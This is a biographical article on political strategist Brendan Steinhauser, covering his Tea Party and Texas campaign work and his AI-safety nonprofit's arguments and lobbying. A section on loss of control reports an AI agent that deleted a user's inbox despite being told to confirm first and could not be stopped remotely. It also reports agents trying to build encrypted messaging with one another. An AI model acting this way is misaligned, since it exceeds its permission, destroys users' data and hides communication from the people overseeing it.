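# Brendan Steinhauser: from Republican strategist to head of the Alliance for Secure AI

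## Grassroots organizing and Texas campaigns: Steinhauser's career before AI

Brendan Steinhauser is an American political strategist who organized conservative activists and ran Republican campaigns for about two decades before he became chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, a bipartisan nonprofit that he launched in Washington in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Brendan Steinhauser* author page describes the group's purpose as educating policymakers and the public about advanced AI. The group focuses on AI risk, the possibility of serious harm from AI, ranging from present harms to users to humans losing control of the technology. Much of the worry about losing control concerns superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The Village Voice's *What Happens When AI Starts to Think for Itself*, which carries the Alliance's byline, uses a slightly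 stricter definition, machines that surpass people "in every respect". The Alliance is not the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that Nvidia launched in July 2026, although search results often mix the two.

### FreedomWorks and the Tea Party

Steinhauser worked as a grassroots organizer, recruiting and training ordinary people to press politicians through meetings, calls, marches and votes. At the University of Texas he belonged to the Young Conservatives of Texas. He later set up a sister group in California and wrote *The Conservative Revolution*, a handbook for right-wing student activists. According to SourceWatch's *Brendan Steinhauser*, an entry in a wiki openly hostile to conservative activist groups, he also led the Washington chapter of Protest Warrior, which staged provocative counter-protests at anti-war rallies, and taught "grassroots methods" around the country for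 the Leadership Institute, a training school for conservatives. Despite the wiki's tone, the entry establishes that he was organizing small protests years before the Tea Party, the conservative movement against federal spending and debt, began in 2009.

By then he worked for FreedomWorks, first as grassroots manager and then as director of federal and state campaigns. FreedomWorks, which dissolved in 2024, was a free-market advocacy group led by Dick Armey, a former Republican House majority leader. It wanted lower taxes, less regulation and privatized Social Security, and it claimed 800,000 members. It and its allies lacked a mass movement. The sociologists Rafail and McCarthy write in *The Rise, Fall, and Influence of the Tea Party Insurgency* that these groups had tried several times to start one, with little success.

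Their opportunity came in February 2009, when Rick Santelli, an editor at the business channel CNBC, ranted on air after the financial bailout and called for a "Chicago Tea Party". Steinhauser was watching and liked the idea, but he could not find anyone willing to dump tea into the Chicago River, according to *A Lovely Day For A Tea Party*, a segment from public radio's *To the Best of Our Knowledge*. A coalition of advocacy groups that included FreedomWorks then set up a website, taxdayteaparty.com, where strangers could plan a protest in their own town. On April 15, the deadline for filing federal taxes, crowds rallied in more than a thousand communities. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tea Party 101*, a 2010 explainer, credits Steinhauser and operatives like him with building the movement's backbone, the websites and Facebook pages that angry voters then filled.

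The Taxpayer March on Washington followed on September 12. The Alliance for Secure AI's *Staff* page names Steinhauser as the march's lead organizer and calls it the largest protest by limited-government activists in American history. That claim comes from his own organization and depends a good deal on who counts as a limited-government activist.

In 2010, Time magazine profiled Steinhauser, then 29, as one of the operatives trying to help the Tea Party influence elections. It described his work as training recruits in social networking, voter outreach and grassroots organizing.

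Asked for his political heroes, Steinhauser named William F. Buckley Jr. and Saul Alinsky and called them both revolutionaries. Buckley founded the magazine *National Review* in 1955 and did as much as any writer to turn American conservatism into a coherent movement. His first book criticized the teaching at Yale, where he had studied, which may have appealed to Steinhauser as the author of a campus handbook. Alinsky was a left-wing Chicago community organizer who, from the late 1930s, helped people in poor neighborhoods band together against employers, landlords and city hall. He set down his methods in *Rules for Radicals* (1971). An organizer of his kind asks people in a neighborhood what bothers them and builds an organization around complaints that it has some chance of settling. Steinhauser shared Buckley's aims, but a fair amount of his later campaign work resembles Alinsky's. In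 the same interview he said he hoped to be at FreedomWorks in five years' time, but he left after about two.

Critics accused FreedomWorks of astroturfing, which means presenting a campaign funded and directed by wealthy backers as a spontaneous popular movement. The Christian Science Monitor cited a *Washington Post* report that tied the Tea Party, through FreedomWorks, to the insurer MetLife, the tobacco company Philip Morris and foundations of the Scaife family, long-standing donors to conservative causes. Chris Harris of Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, argued more carefully that the protesters' passion was real but that business interests were using it for ends the protesters did not have in mind. Tea Party supporters replied that the movement's amateurish feel proved it was genuine, and that nobody could call it both incompetent and a vast conspiracy. This argument is weak, because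 a campaign with rich sponsors can also be badly run.

A better defense is that FreedomWorks served activists who already existed, and here Rafail and McCarthy supply evidence that supports it about halfway. On the launch, the critics are right. National groups staged the first coordinated protests in February 2009, wrote the core message and supplied the online tools, and the two sociologists themselves apply the word "Astroturf" to this upper layer of the movement. The several thousand local chapters were another matter. Local activists set up nearly all of them independently and kept only loose ties with the national groups, which, with rare exceptions, gave them no resources after the first wave. (That finding sits a little awkwardly beside Time's picture of Steinhauser training recruits, who may have been among the exceptions.)

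Before 2009, many people agreed with the cause but had not yet acted on it. Rafail and McCarthy call these people a "sentiment pool", which decades of conservative advocacy had helped to fill. So FreedomWorks did not create these opinions in 2009, and it did not run the chapters, but it did help get people who already agreed to take part, which is roughly an organizer's job. The part of the charge that still stands concerns who paid and whether the protesters knew. The loose ties also had a drawback. When local protests dwindled, the national groups did little to revive them, and within a decade grassroots Tea Party activism had almost completely disappeared.

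### Why an establishment senator hired a Tea Party organizer

Armey resigned from FreedomWorks late in 2012, and Steinhauser quit soon afterward. He joined the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank in Austin, where SourceWatch lists him as communications director of the Right on Crime project. Right on Crime makes conservative arguments for relying less on prison, including its cost to taxpayers. Steinhauser stayed only about half a year, but this was probably the first time in his career that he tried to persuade conservatives to support a cause many of them associated with liberals.

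In July 2013 Senator John Cornyn hired Steinhauser to manage his 2014 re-election campaign. The match seemed strange because Steinhauser was known for going after Republicans like Cornyn. Cornyn had been a judge and state attorney general before entering the Senate in 2002, and was now minority whip, the second-ranking Republican there. When Steinhauser joined the think tank that January, a *Dallas Morning News* headline described him as the FreedomWorks official who had vowed to help topple Joe Straus, the Republican speaker of the Texas House.

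Ted Cruz's rise explains why Cornyn hired Steinhauser. In 2012 Cruz, with Tea Party support, had beaten Lieutenant Governor David Dewhurst, the establishment's choice, for the Republican nomination to the state's other Senate seat. By early 2013, The Texas Tribune's *Politics* page was reporting that political observers thought Cornyn had moved perceptibly to the right since Cruz's arrival. If he had done so for fear of being "Dewhursted", they thought he had little to worry about. Roll Call's *Cornyn Hires Top Tea Party Operative for Campaign* called the hire most likely an attempt to win favor with the Tea Party base, and noted that forecasters rated the seat safe for Republicans. If the general election was safe, the primary was the only contest Cornyn could plausibly lose, so it made sense to hire someone who knew the people most likely to organize against him. The Texas Tribune's *Political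 People and their Moves* similarly described the hire as help in navigating a party that had changed a great deal since Cornyn last ran in 2008.

Steinhauser's part in Cruz's victory was disputed from the start. Cornyn's news release said he had led FreedomWorks' effort to elect Cruz. FreedomWorks answered that he "did not lead our efforts to elect Ted Cruz", as Roll Call's *FreedomWorks Vs. John Cornyn* (2013) reported. Other accounts of his time there say, more safely, that he "helped" Cruz, Marco Rubio, Mike Lee, Rand Paul and Pat Toomey.

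The hire did not stop conservatives from attacking Cornyn either. In August, FreedomWorks ran digital ads against him for withdrawing his support from a letter by Senator Lee of Utah that amounted to a threat to shut down the government. Cornyn called this a disagreement about tactics among friends, and his spokesman noted that FreedomWorks' own scorecard gave him 92 percent. That fall, Cornyn broke with Cruz on a procedural vote over a spending bill, and some conservatives treated the vote as support for Obamacare. Aasen (2013), the managing editor of the North Texas public radio station KERA, reported the grassroots fury but also that it might have no effect, because Texas is huge and campaigning there is extremely expensive.

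Representative Steve Stockman entered the primary against Cornyn on the last day for filing. He said that Cruz had been right and Cornyn wrong, a line that TheBlaze put in the headline of *Tea Party Favorite Will Challenge Texas Sen. John Cornyn* (2013). Two days later, The Texas Tribune (2013) reported, the Cornyn campaign had a letter from George Strake, a former state party chairman and early Cruz backer, who called Cruz and Cornyn the best conservative team of any state's senators. The campaign was using the letter, as it had used the hiring of Steinhauser, to gain credibility with Cruz's side of the party. Cornyn won the primary easily, but the result is poor evidence of anyone's skill because Stockman started so late in a state where campaigning is expensive.

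### The outreach of 2014

The campaign also sought out people who seldom heard from Republicans. The idea was Cornyn's, according to a June 2014 report in The Texas Tribune. At their first meeting, the senator handed Steinhauser a 2010 article about how Canada's Conservative Party had won over immigrant and minority communities, some of whom had thought it racist, by "showing up and breaking bread". The article described one official's day around Montreal: a speech at a Jewish community center, a town hall in Chinatown, a meeting with Egyptians, Pakistanis and Iraqis, and an event with Afghans. Cornyn said he wanted to do the same in Texas.

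Steinhauser brought what the campaign described as Tea Party-style organizing. Staff members joined thousands of Indian Americans at a Holi festival in Rosenberg and visited the Rio Grande Valley's colonias, poor and mostly Hispanic settlements near the Mexican border. In an East Austin park where a mostly Black crowd was celebrating Juneteenth, which marks the end of slavery, Steinhauser and the county Republican chairman, James Dickey, asked people which issues concerned them most. Their answers included gas prices, property taxes and schools. The two men also invited people to say on video what the day meant to them.

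At such events the campaign collected names and contact details, which it planned to share with the state and national parties. It also planned to follow up with Facebook advertisements in voters' native languages. It already had a website in Spanish and was about to launch one in Vietnamese, the third most spoken language in Texas. Staff sometimes offered practical help, such as getting a city permit for a parade. Most of this resembled Alinsky's approach, in which organizers go where people already gather, ask questions before talking, fix small problems, and write down everyone's name.

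The partnership with the League of United Latin American Citizens (LULAC), a Hispanic civil rights group, was the hardest test, because LULAC had long fought Cornyn over health care and immigration and had sued over Texas Republicans' redistricting plan in 2011. After two months of contact, the two sides were planning an education summit for the following January. Steinhauser said that LULAC's members had at first wondered what the campaign was doing there, but "we kept showing up, and now we're buds". Gavino Fernandez Jr., a LULAC district director, called the arrangement "very unusual" and said that Republicans typically stayed away from his community.

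Democrats were scornful. James Aldrete, a consultant who had worked for Cornyn's opponent, David Alameel, called the outreach "window dressing" and asked why Cornyn had waited until so late in his career to try it. Alameel's spokesman said Cornyn had spent 12 years in the Senate voting against Latinos, women and working families. Both men had an obvious interest in criticizing him, but they had a point about substance. That same month, the Texas Republican Party adopted a platform that dropped its support for a provisional visa program and called for an end to in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants. Steinhauser said that Cornyn had taken no position on the platform, and that the rhetoric on immigration had alienated some voters but Republicans could overcome this. The campaign was changing who it talked to and how, but there is little sign that it was changing how Cornyn would vote.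 Still, the campaign spent two months with an organization that had sued its party, which is more than a quick photo opportunity usually involves, and Fernandez, who had no reason to flatter a Republican, plainly thought the contact was worthwhile.

The Tribune's report on this outreach came out about five months before the election, so it is evidence of the campaign's effort but not of whether the effort won votes. Cornyn started from a low baseline, having taken 36 percent of Latino voters and 8 percent of African American voters in 2008, according to exit polls. Even a clear rise in those figures would be hard to credit to festivals and websites. Cornyn was an incumbent running 11 points ahead of a weak opponent in a Republican state, and Greg Abbott, the party's candidate for governor, was also courting Hispanic voters with a Spanish-language website and television advertising. The campaign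 said it was laying groundwork for later elections, which may well have been sincere but also made it conveniently hard to call the project a failure.

### McCaul, Crenshaw and the Austin firm

After 2014 Steinhauser worked mainly as a consultant. He led Steinhauser Strategies, an Austin firm he had co-founded, until he moved to the Alliance. It offered public relations, government affairs and political consulting. The Alliance's staff page dates the firm's launch to 2012, which would mean it formally existed while he was still at FreedomWorks and during his Right on Crime and Cornyn jobs. The same page mentions advocacy campaigns on subjects from education to criminal justice, and time teaching political science at St. Edward's University in Austin.

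One of Steinhauser's clients was Representative Michael McCaul, whose district ran east from Austin. Some summaries of Steinhauser's career have him running McCaul's campaigns. The biography in To the Best of Our Knowledge's *Brendan Steinhauser*, written while he was working for McCaul, describes him only as a political adviser. It also describes McCaul as chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, a post he gave up at the start of 2019, so Steinhauser advised him sometime between the end of the Cornyn race and 2018. McCaul won his first race, in 2004, by more than 60 points, but he won by only four in 2018, when Republicans lost two suburban seats elsewhere in Texas. CNN (2019) judged from McCaul's later behavior that he knew his earlier campaigns had been a little listless. An outsider can't tell how much Steinhauser helped or hurt McCaul in the 2018 race.

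His part in Dan Crenshaw's first race is better documented, though the account comes from a podcast on the site of Campaign Sidekick, a company that sells voter-contact software, and the host clearly admired both men. Crenshaw, a retired Navy SEAL officer, ran for an open House seat in the Houston area in 2018. He reached the Republican runoff by fewer than 200 votes, ahead of a candidate who had put millions of dollars of her own into the race, and then won the runoff by the widest margin of any Republican congressional contest in Texas that year. Steinhauser was the general consultant, an outside strategist who helps plan a campaign and coordinate the people working on it. The podcast also presents him as a specialist in "data-driven" campaigns. Knowing which doors to knock on could easily have mattered more than anything said on television, since Crenshaw reached the runoff by so few votes.

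None of these three politicians will sit in the next Congress. McCaul announced in September 2025 that he would not run again, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Crenshaw lost the Republican primary in March 2026 to Steve Toth, who attacked him as soft on immigration. Toth credited much of his win to the "micro work" of building relationships in the district, The Texas Tribune reported. Texas Republicans nominated Ken Paxton for the Senate over Cornyn, and Texas Observer's *Can James Talarico Do Better than Beto?* reported that the Democratic nominee was already touring the state to campaign against Paxton. Steinhauser's best-known clients will therefore leave Washington about eighteen months after he set up the Alliance there.

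## Why a free-market conservative wants limits on AI

Steinhauser was working on the Alliance by 2024, months before it had a public name. Tina Nguyen gave that date while interviewing him for The Verge's *Both sides of the aisle hate the AI moratorium* in December 2025, and he did not dispute it. She dated the launch to July 2025, which is probably a month late. The group's trademark application, reproduced in trademarkregistration.app's *The Alliance for Secure AI*, lists June 3 as the day it first used the name. The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) covered the start of its six-figure advertising campaign on June 30. The trademark applicant was Future Tech Insights Inc., apparently the nonprofit's legal name, which received its federal tax exemption in 2025 according to Granted AI's *Future Tech Insights Inc*.

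His exact part in founding the Alliance is less clear. Nguyen called him a cofounder, and the wiki article *Alliance for Secure AI* calls him the founder. The staff page of The Alliance for Secure AI calls him neither. It lists him as CEO and describes his career "before joining the Alliance", an odd phrase if he had started it alone. Nobody seems to have named a second founder, so chief executive is the safest description. He signed a January lobbying report for The Alliance for Secure AI Action (2026) under the same title, and he sits on the board of the AI Policy Institute.

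Steinhauser does not seem to have said publicly what first drew him to the subject. He told Nguyen that public awareness was "just not there" through most of 2024 but picked up late that year, and he credited journalists such as Kevin Roose and Ezra Klein of *The New York Times*. He also pointed to the "DeepSeek moment" of January 2025, when a Chinese company released a model that rivaled American ones at what it said was a much lower cost. If he was already working on the Alliance in 2024, DeepSeek came too late to have convinced him. His background offers only a few hints. He has a master's degree in statecraft and international affairs, and in 2020 he joined the Texas State Guard, where he earned an emergency management badge.

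### An exception to the usual rule

Steinhauser presents his position on AI as an exception to the free-market views he still holds. Nguyen asked him about Senator Ted Cruz, who had spent part of that year trying to stop states from regulating AI, as The Texas Tribune reported in *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025). Steinhauser said that he respected and shared Cruz's dislike of "burdensome or onerous regulations on industry", but that advanced AI is "a different category". He said people "could easily lose control of it" and the companies building it are "clearly not taking the safety precautions that they need".

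He drew the conclusion a few months later in The Fayette County Record's *Steinhauser Discusses AI, Data Centers, National Security, and Humanity's Future*, an interview with the newspaper of the Texas county where he grew up. Companies, he said, should have to show that they can control AI "before they continue to build this super intelligence". (The interview carries no date, but Steinhauser speaks of the present as "about March or April", and the events he mentions point to 2026.)

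This moves the burden of proof away from the government. In most markets, a free-market conservative wants the government to show that a product does harm before restricting it, and trusts lost customers and lawsuits to discipline a careless company. Both work after the damage is done. If a company lost control of a system more capable than its operators, there might be nobody able to sue it or switch to a competitor. Steinhauser doesn't spell out this step, but he needs it, because ordinary liability law can handle plenty of dangerous products. His case therefore depends almost entirely on whether losing control is a real possibility.

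Steinhauser gave the Record the example of Summer Yue, who works at Meta's superintelligence lab. Yue was testing OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. She told it to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her inbox anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Steinhauser called this "a very basic form of AI" and said that much more powerful forms were coming. The incident is weak evidence that superintelligence would escape human control, since Yue lost only email, but it does show that an agent can fail to follow an instruction even from someone who should know how to give one.

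He also mentioned agents that tried to develop an encrypted messaging system with one another. Lisa Musick, a local columnist, described something similar more cautiously after Steinhauser spoke to the county's Republican women. She wrote in The Fayette County Record's *AI Makes News Locally in Changing Landscape* that some models in controlled environments had created a shorthand for communicating, but that this was not a sign of consciousness or intent.

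Neither story shows that people would lose control of a far more capable system, but the deleted inbox is relevant to Steinhauser's demand. If an agent doesn't reliably wait for permission before deleting email, its developer will have trouble showing that it can control a more capable system.

Steinhauser has done less to support his claim that the companies are careless. He told Nguyen there was "a ton of evidence" but did not elaborate. Later in the interview he pointed to what technology companies had done with social media, and the Alliance has criticized Meta and OpenAI over harm to children. Those are reasons to distrust the companies' judgment, but a firm could be careless about the chatbots it offers teenagers and still be careful about containing its most powerful models.

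The Alliance for Secure AI's formal program is milder than its chief executive's remark about superintelligence. Its *Our Priorities* calls for baseline standards for testing advanced models before and after release, human control over consequential decisions, and clearer product liability, so that companies answer for foreseeable harm. It also opposes treating AI systems as legal persons, presumably so that a developer could not shift the blame onto its product. Free-market conservatives have often preferred liability to detailed rules because it makes a business pay for damage but lets the business decide how to prevent it. By Steinhauser's own reasoning, however, liability comes too late in the case he fears most. Testing before release would have to prevent that case, and it is not obvious what test could show that people could control a system smarter than its testers.

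### Narrow and general AI

Steinhauser does not want to stop AI altogether. He told the Record that "a narrow usage of AI is really good" and would create wealth and help cure diseases. He also said AI might bring a century of scientific progress in a decade. Narrow AI normally does one kind of task, such as reading medical scans or forecasting demand for electricity, while general AI can do nearly any task. He called superintelligence, the most powerful form of general AI, a "competitor species", a phrase he attributed to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

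The distinction is useful to a free-market conservative because it lets him welcome most of the AI business and object only to the race toward superintelligence. But his word was "usage", and the same general-purpose model can have many narrow uses, such as drafting a contract or helping design a drug, which blurs the distinction. If the century of progress he hopes for needs general models, a rule that slowed work on more capable ones would hold back some of it. He could answer that keeping control is worth waiting longer for a cure. That is a reasonable trade to propose, but in the interview he described the benefits and the dangers almost as if they came from separate systems.

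### Creative destruction and the job forecast

The Record also raised the objection that new opportunities followed when trains and cars put stagecoach drivers out of work, and when "computer" stopped being a job title for a person who did calculations. Steinhauser said economists call this creative destruction, in which one industry declines while another that uses resources more efficiently grows elsewhere. He agreed that the pattern had held for 200 years, and in many ways for a thousand, and had lifted people out of poverty, but said, "My argument would be this is different."

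Cruz, also a Texas Republican, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. Axios' *Where the dividing lines fall on the state AI pause* (2025) quoted him as saying that a "light-touch" approach to new technologies had been "incredibly successful in promoting American innovation and jobs". He and Steinhauser largely agree about that history but disagree about whether AI resembles earlier technologies.

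Steinhauser is right only if AI breaks the second half of the pattern, in which people move into new jobs. Trains took work from coach drivers, but people were still needed to lay track, sell tickets and run the hotels that grew up beside the stations. A system that could do nearly any mental task might take the new jobs as quickly as the old ones. The change could also come faster. Cars took decades to replace horses, which gave a coachman's children time to train for something else, while Steinhauser speaks of AI overtaking human intellect in potentially "a couple of years". These are reasonable grounds for expecting a break, but they depend on employers adopting the technology, and robots would have to take over a great deal of manual work before most jobs disappeared.

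According to the Record, Steinhauser thinks AI could replace 70 to 90 percent of all jobs. The paper paraphrased his forecast without saying when this would happen or how he reached the estimate, so employment figures can't refute it.

His forecast for programmers is easier to test because it has a date. He told the Record that Schmidt had predicted AI would do 90 percent of coding by about that spring, that "we're there", and that maybe one software engineer in ten would still have a job a year later. Steinhauser seems to have merged two predictions. Schmidt said in April 2025 that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year. The 90 percent figure is better known from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said in March 2025 that AI would be writing that share of code within three to six months.

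The slip matters because software can write a large share of code without replacing the same share of programmers. When software writes nine lines in ten, somebody still has to decide what to build and check the result, and companies may order more code as it gets cheaper. The jobs forecast will come true only if nine in ten programmers lose their work within a year, and it will very probably fail because only a few months of that year remain.

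The Alliance's requests on jobs are modest beside these numbers. It wants transparency about how AI affects employment, investment in helping workers change occupations, and broad sharing of the gains from automation. Sharing the gains is a surprising goal for a group led by a FreedomWorks veteran, but it makes more sense if he really expects most jobs to disappear.

### Cruz's objection about China

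According to Steinhauser, Senator Cruz follows AI's harms and thinks about superintelligence, but resists limits mainly because he believes that China will build the technology regardless, so the United States has to beat China. Steinhauser said he asked Cruz whether the two countries could race commercially but agree not to race to superintelligence, and Cruz did not believe they could.

If Cruz is right, American limits would hold back only the United States. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina made a related argument against separate state laws, telling The Dispatch that China's Communist Party would "put their foot on the accelerator" while Americans put water in their own gas tank. Tillis was objecting to fifty sets of rules, so a single national testing law would address much of his complaint, but not Cruz's.

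Steinhauser partly accepts Cruz's reason for hurrying. When the Record asked about China, he said that cyber warfare would become "a game of speed" and "not one you want to lose", and he described Chinese attacks that could shut down American power, water and communications. Later in the interview, he countered that if people build something they can't control, "we're all in the same boat", and added that he had no better argument than that.

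The argument is stronger than he made it sound, provided that both governments believe it. If the first country to build superintelligence would probably lose control of it, China's leaders, who guard their own power closely, would have a selfish reason to hold back, and a deal would not depend on goodwill. But if each side thinks it has a decent chance of keeping control and fears that the other will get there first, each has reason to hurry, even though both would be safer if neither did. Cruz and Steinhauser may therefore disagree less about China than about how likely loss of control is. A deal would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a data center that trains a commercial model looks much like one that trains something more dangerous. The blurred line between narrow and general AI is a problem here too, because the deal Steinhauser described to Cruz requires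 somebody to draw it.

The Alliance for Secure AI also has a reply that doesn't depend on a treaty. It calls for limiting adversaries' access to the most advanced American chips and closing the loopholes through which restricted technology escapes. If the controls work, China falls further behind and American companies can take more time for testing. How much more depends on enforcement and on how fast China learns to make its own chips, and the policy could well make Beijing less willing to sign any agreement.

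### Is the danger a sales pitch?

Other critics doubt that AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could destroy humanity or permanently end humanity's control over its future. Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook who became a prominent critic of the company, regards talk of this risk as a sales pitch. His suspicion has some logic, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful, which can appeal to investors, and fear of a future catastrophe can draw attention away from harm that existing products already do.

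Steinhauser is somewhat vulnerable to this charge, because some of his most alarming material comes from industry figures such as Schmidt. But he shares the suspicion of salesmanship. In *Shifting the Narrative*, a promotional article about the Alliance in International Business Times, he complained that companies were selling AI as "a miracle cure" while very few people asked what they might be giving up. The charge of distraction also fits the Alliance poorly, since it campaigns on children's safety, lost jobs and data centers' electricity use.

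A seller's motive for making a claim does not make the claim false. Much of the industry has also spent heavily to prevent the laws that public fear might produce. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). McNamee could fairly answer that companies want both the mystique and the freedom from rules. That is probably true of some of them, but their motives don't show whether anyone can control the systems.

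Some skeptics blame the sellers of AI for the fear of it, while the Trump administration blames effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people prioritize AI risk. Neither accusation settles whether the fear is justified. Forlini (2026) reported in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the administration has attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom", and that critics call the attack a distraction from growing public concern. Hashim and Irwin reported that the new Super Intelligence Force used its first meeting, in October 2026, to commission a report on AI risk that covers control of the models, cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also gave Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, the job of setting up ways to report incidents. Commissioning a report commits nobody to its findings, but people who thought the whole subject was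 marketing would have little reason to ask for one.

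## Building a left-right coalition: campaign methods at the Alliance

The Alliance bought television time within four weeks of first using its name. The campaign began on June 30, 2025, cost six figures and covered only the Washington area. It had two ads, one for conservative viewers and one for liberals. This approach, called segmented messaging, gives different audiences different reasons to support the same cause.

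### Two ads for two audiences

The spot on Fox News and Newsmax showed Senator Cruz on his podcast asking Elon Musk, "What are the odds of killer robots annihilating humanity?" Musk put them at about 20 percent. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, then warned that the "productivity" promised by technology companies means eliminating human tech workers. Viewers of MSNBC and CNN instead heard Ezra Klein call AI "the single most disruptive thing to hit labor markets — ever". Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont added that today's jobs "ain't going to be here in 10 or 15 years".

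The spots differ more in their speakers than in their claims. Both warn about jobs, though only the conservative one also warns about killer robots, and neither contradicts the other. The Hill described both on the day they began running, so the Alliance is very unlikely to have been hiding either message from the other audience.

Segmented messaging becomes dishonest when the reasons given to different audiences can't all be true, or when the policies promised to them conflict. For instance, a group could tell conservatives it wants Washington to leave the states alone and tell liberals it wants a strong federal regulator. The Alliance comes fairly close to this problem because it defends state AI laws and asks for baseline testing standards. These positions are compatible if federal standards set a minimum that states may exceed, but a conservative who joined to keep Washington out might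 still feel misled when federal rules took effect.

The use of Cruz is more questionable. That same week, he was leading the Senate effort to stop states from regulating AI, and a viewer who didn't know this could easily have mistaken him for an ally of the Alliance.

Steinhauser's own forecasts are less consistent than the ads. In an April op-ed in The Washington Times (2026), he wrote that a "job apocalypse" was imminent. In the Washington Examiner, he wrote that AI "will not collapse our labor force but kill it slowly" and told readers to prepare for decades of mitigation instead of an apocalypse. Both papers have mostly conservative readers, so differences in audience don't explain the inconsistency. The April op-ed also said that AI could destroy 300 million jobs, nearly 10 percent of the global workforce. At about the same time, he gave his hometown newspaper a figure of 70 to 90 percent.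 He may have had different time spans in mind, but he didn't give them.

One source, the promotional article in International Business Times, links the Alliance's communications to Steinhauser's earlier career, but only in general terms. It credits "years of political and grassroots campaigns" for his team's ability to reach audiences. The more specific link, to the Cornyn campaign's advertising in voters' own languages, is a plausible inference, but Cornyn's staff went to festivals and asked people what worried them, which a television spot can't do. Ads on cable news in Washington mostly reach people who already follow politics, including congressional staff and reporters, so the Alliance's first campaign was closer to lobbying than to grassroots organizing.

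### Hiring from both parties

Politico has called the Alliance a bipartisan group pushing "a middle-ground approach to AI guardrails", according to the wiki article *Alliance for Secure AI*. Guardrails are legal or technical limits on how companies build and use AI. The Alliance's staff is also bipartisan. Anang Mittal, who directs creative work, was head of digital for the Speaker of the House and, before that, creative director for Mitch McConnell, who was then the Senate Republican leader. The communications director, Peyton Hornberger, and the social media manager, Dylan Oliver, both came from Young Americans for Liberty, a libertarian youth organization.

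On the Democratic side, press secretary Stephanie Justice worked for the Democratic National Committee during the 2024 election. Caleb Knapp, the senior policy manager, ran regional voter turnout for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. Riki Parikh, the policy director, worked for Democratic senators Mark Warner and Michael Bennet and then at the Department of Homeland Security. He also held communications jobs at Meta and LinkedIn, where he presumably learned how technology companies approach lawmakers.

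The Alliance for Secure AI listed ten people in March 2026. Six worked on communications or creative material and two on policy, and none of the biographies mentioned a career in AI research. That looks more like a campaign office than a research institute. By contrast, Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group that lobbies for AI rules, favors technical expertise over people with government connections, according to Legis1, a site that follows lobbying. The Alliance's staffing suits a group that wants to persuade, but it has to rely on outsiders when a company's engineers dispute a technical claim.

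The lobbying is bipartisan too. A tax-exempt charity can do only a limited amount of lobbying, which is the usual reason for setting up a second organization such as The Alliance for Secure AI Action. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) names Steinhauser, Parikh and Knapp as lobbyists, and Steinhauser is the only one of the three with a Republican background. They worked on bills including the GUARD Act, which would keep AI companions away from minors, and the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make employers report layoffs caused by AI. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sponsored the first with Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the second with Parikh's old boss Warner, also a Democrat. Most of the other bills on the list concern exports of advanced chips.

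Steinhauser's past may have shaped the Alliance's hiring, though this is an inference. Before the Alliance, he had mostly worked with Republicans and conservative groups. His two months of meetings with the Hispanic group LULAC may have taught him that people listen more readily to someone familiar, but many Washington groups hire from both parties for the same reason.

### The fight over state laws

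The Alliance entered politics during a fight over a proposed federal moratorium on states making or enforcing their own AI laws. House Republicans put the moratorium into Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which the House passed by a single vote on May 22, 2025. The clause, Section 43201(c), would have lasted ten years and covered local governments as well (Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*).

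Senate leaders planned to pass the bill through reconciliation, a procedure that requires only a simple majority but excludes provisions unrelated to federal money. Cruz therefore attached the moratorium to broadband grants, so a state that regulated AI would risk losing funding. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats. If every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, only four Republicans would need to join them, which made conservative opinion far more important than liberal opinion.

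Bannon campaigned against the clause on his show. On June 27, seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state has a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated with Cruz instead. On June 29 they agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for such laws and for children's safety. Conservative activists attacked the deal. The next day Blackburn abandoned it and offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment early on July 1. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* gives the vote as 99 to 1.

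Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep the clause. Even Cruz voted to remove it because he had already lost, so the margin greatly overstates how many senators wanted states to regulate AI.

The Alliance's ads can't have contributed much to the vote, because they had been running for less than a day when it took place. Blackburn changed her mind on the day they started, but the governors had written three days earlier, and Bannon, whose voice the Alliance used in its own ad, had been reaching conservatives without its help. The ads probably did more for the Alliance, by introducing an unknown group to Washington in a week when Congress was arguing about its subject. The Alliance for Secure AI Action registered to lobby Congress only in late October.

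By then, supporters of preemption, which means federal law overriding state law, were preparing a second attempt, through the annual defense bill. Congress again left it out. The Alliance's lobbyists reported working on that bill, but they also wanted it to include chip controls, so the filing doesn't show how much of their effort went into fighting preemption.

In late 2025, nine Republicans and seven Democrats, a bare majority of the 31-member Texas Senate, signed a letter defending state AI laws. The nine were a little under half of the chamber's Republicans. Texas had passed its own AI law that June, so the signers were partly protecting their own work. The letter was awkward for Cruz because it came from his state and its signers included members of his party. Steinhauser, a former Texas campaign manager, would know how to organize this sort of pressure, but it is unclear whether the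 Alliance had any part in the letter.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. According to K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026), the order was meant to halt state-by-state regulation and prepare for federal preemption. It couldn't repeal state laws, but it directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some of their broadband money. The Alliance opposed the order, as it had the moratorium.

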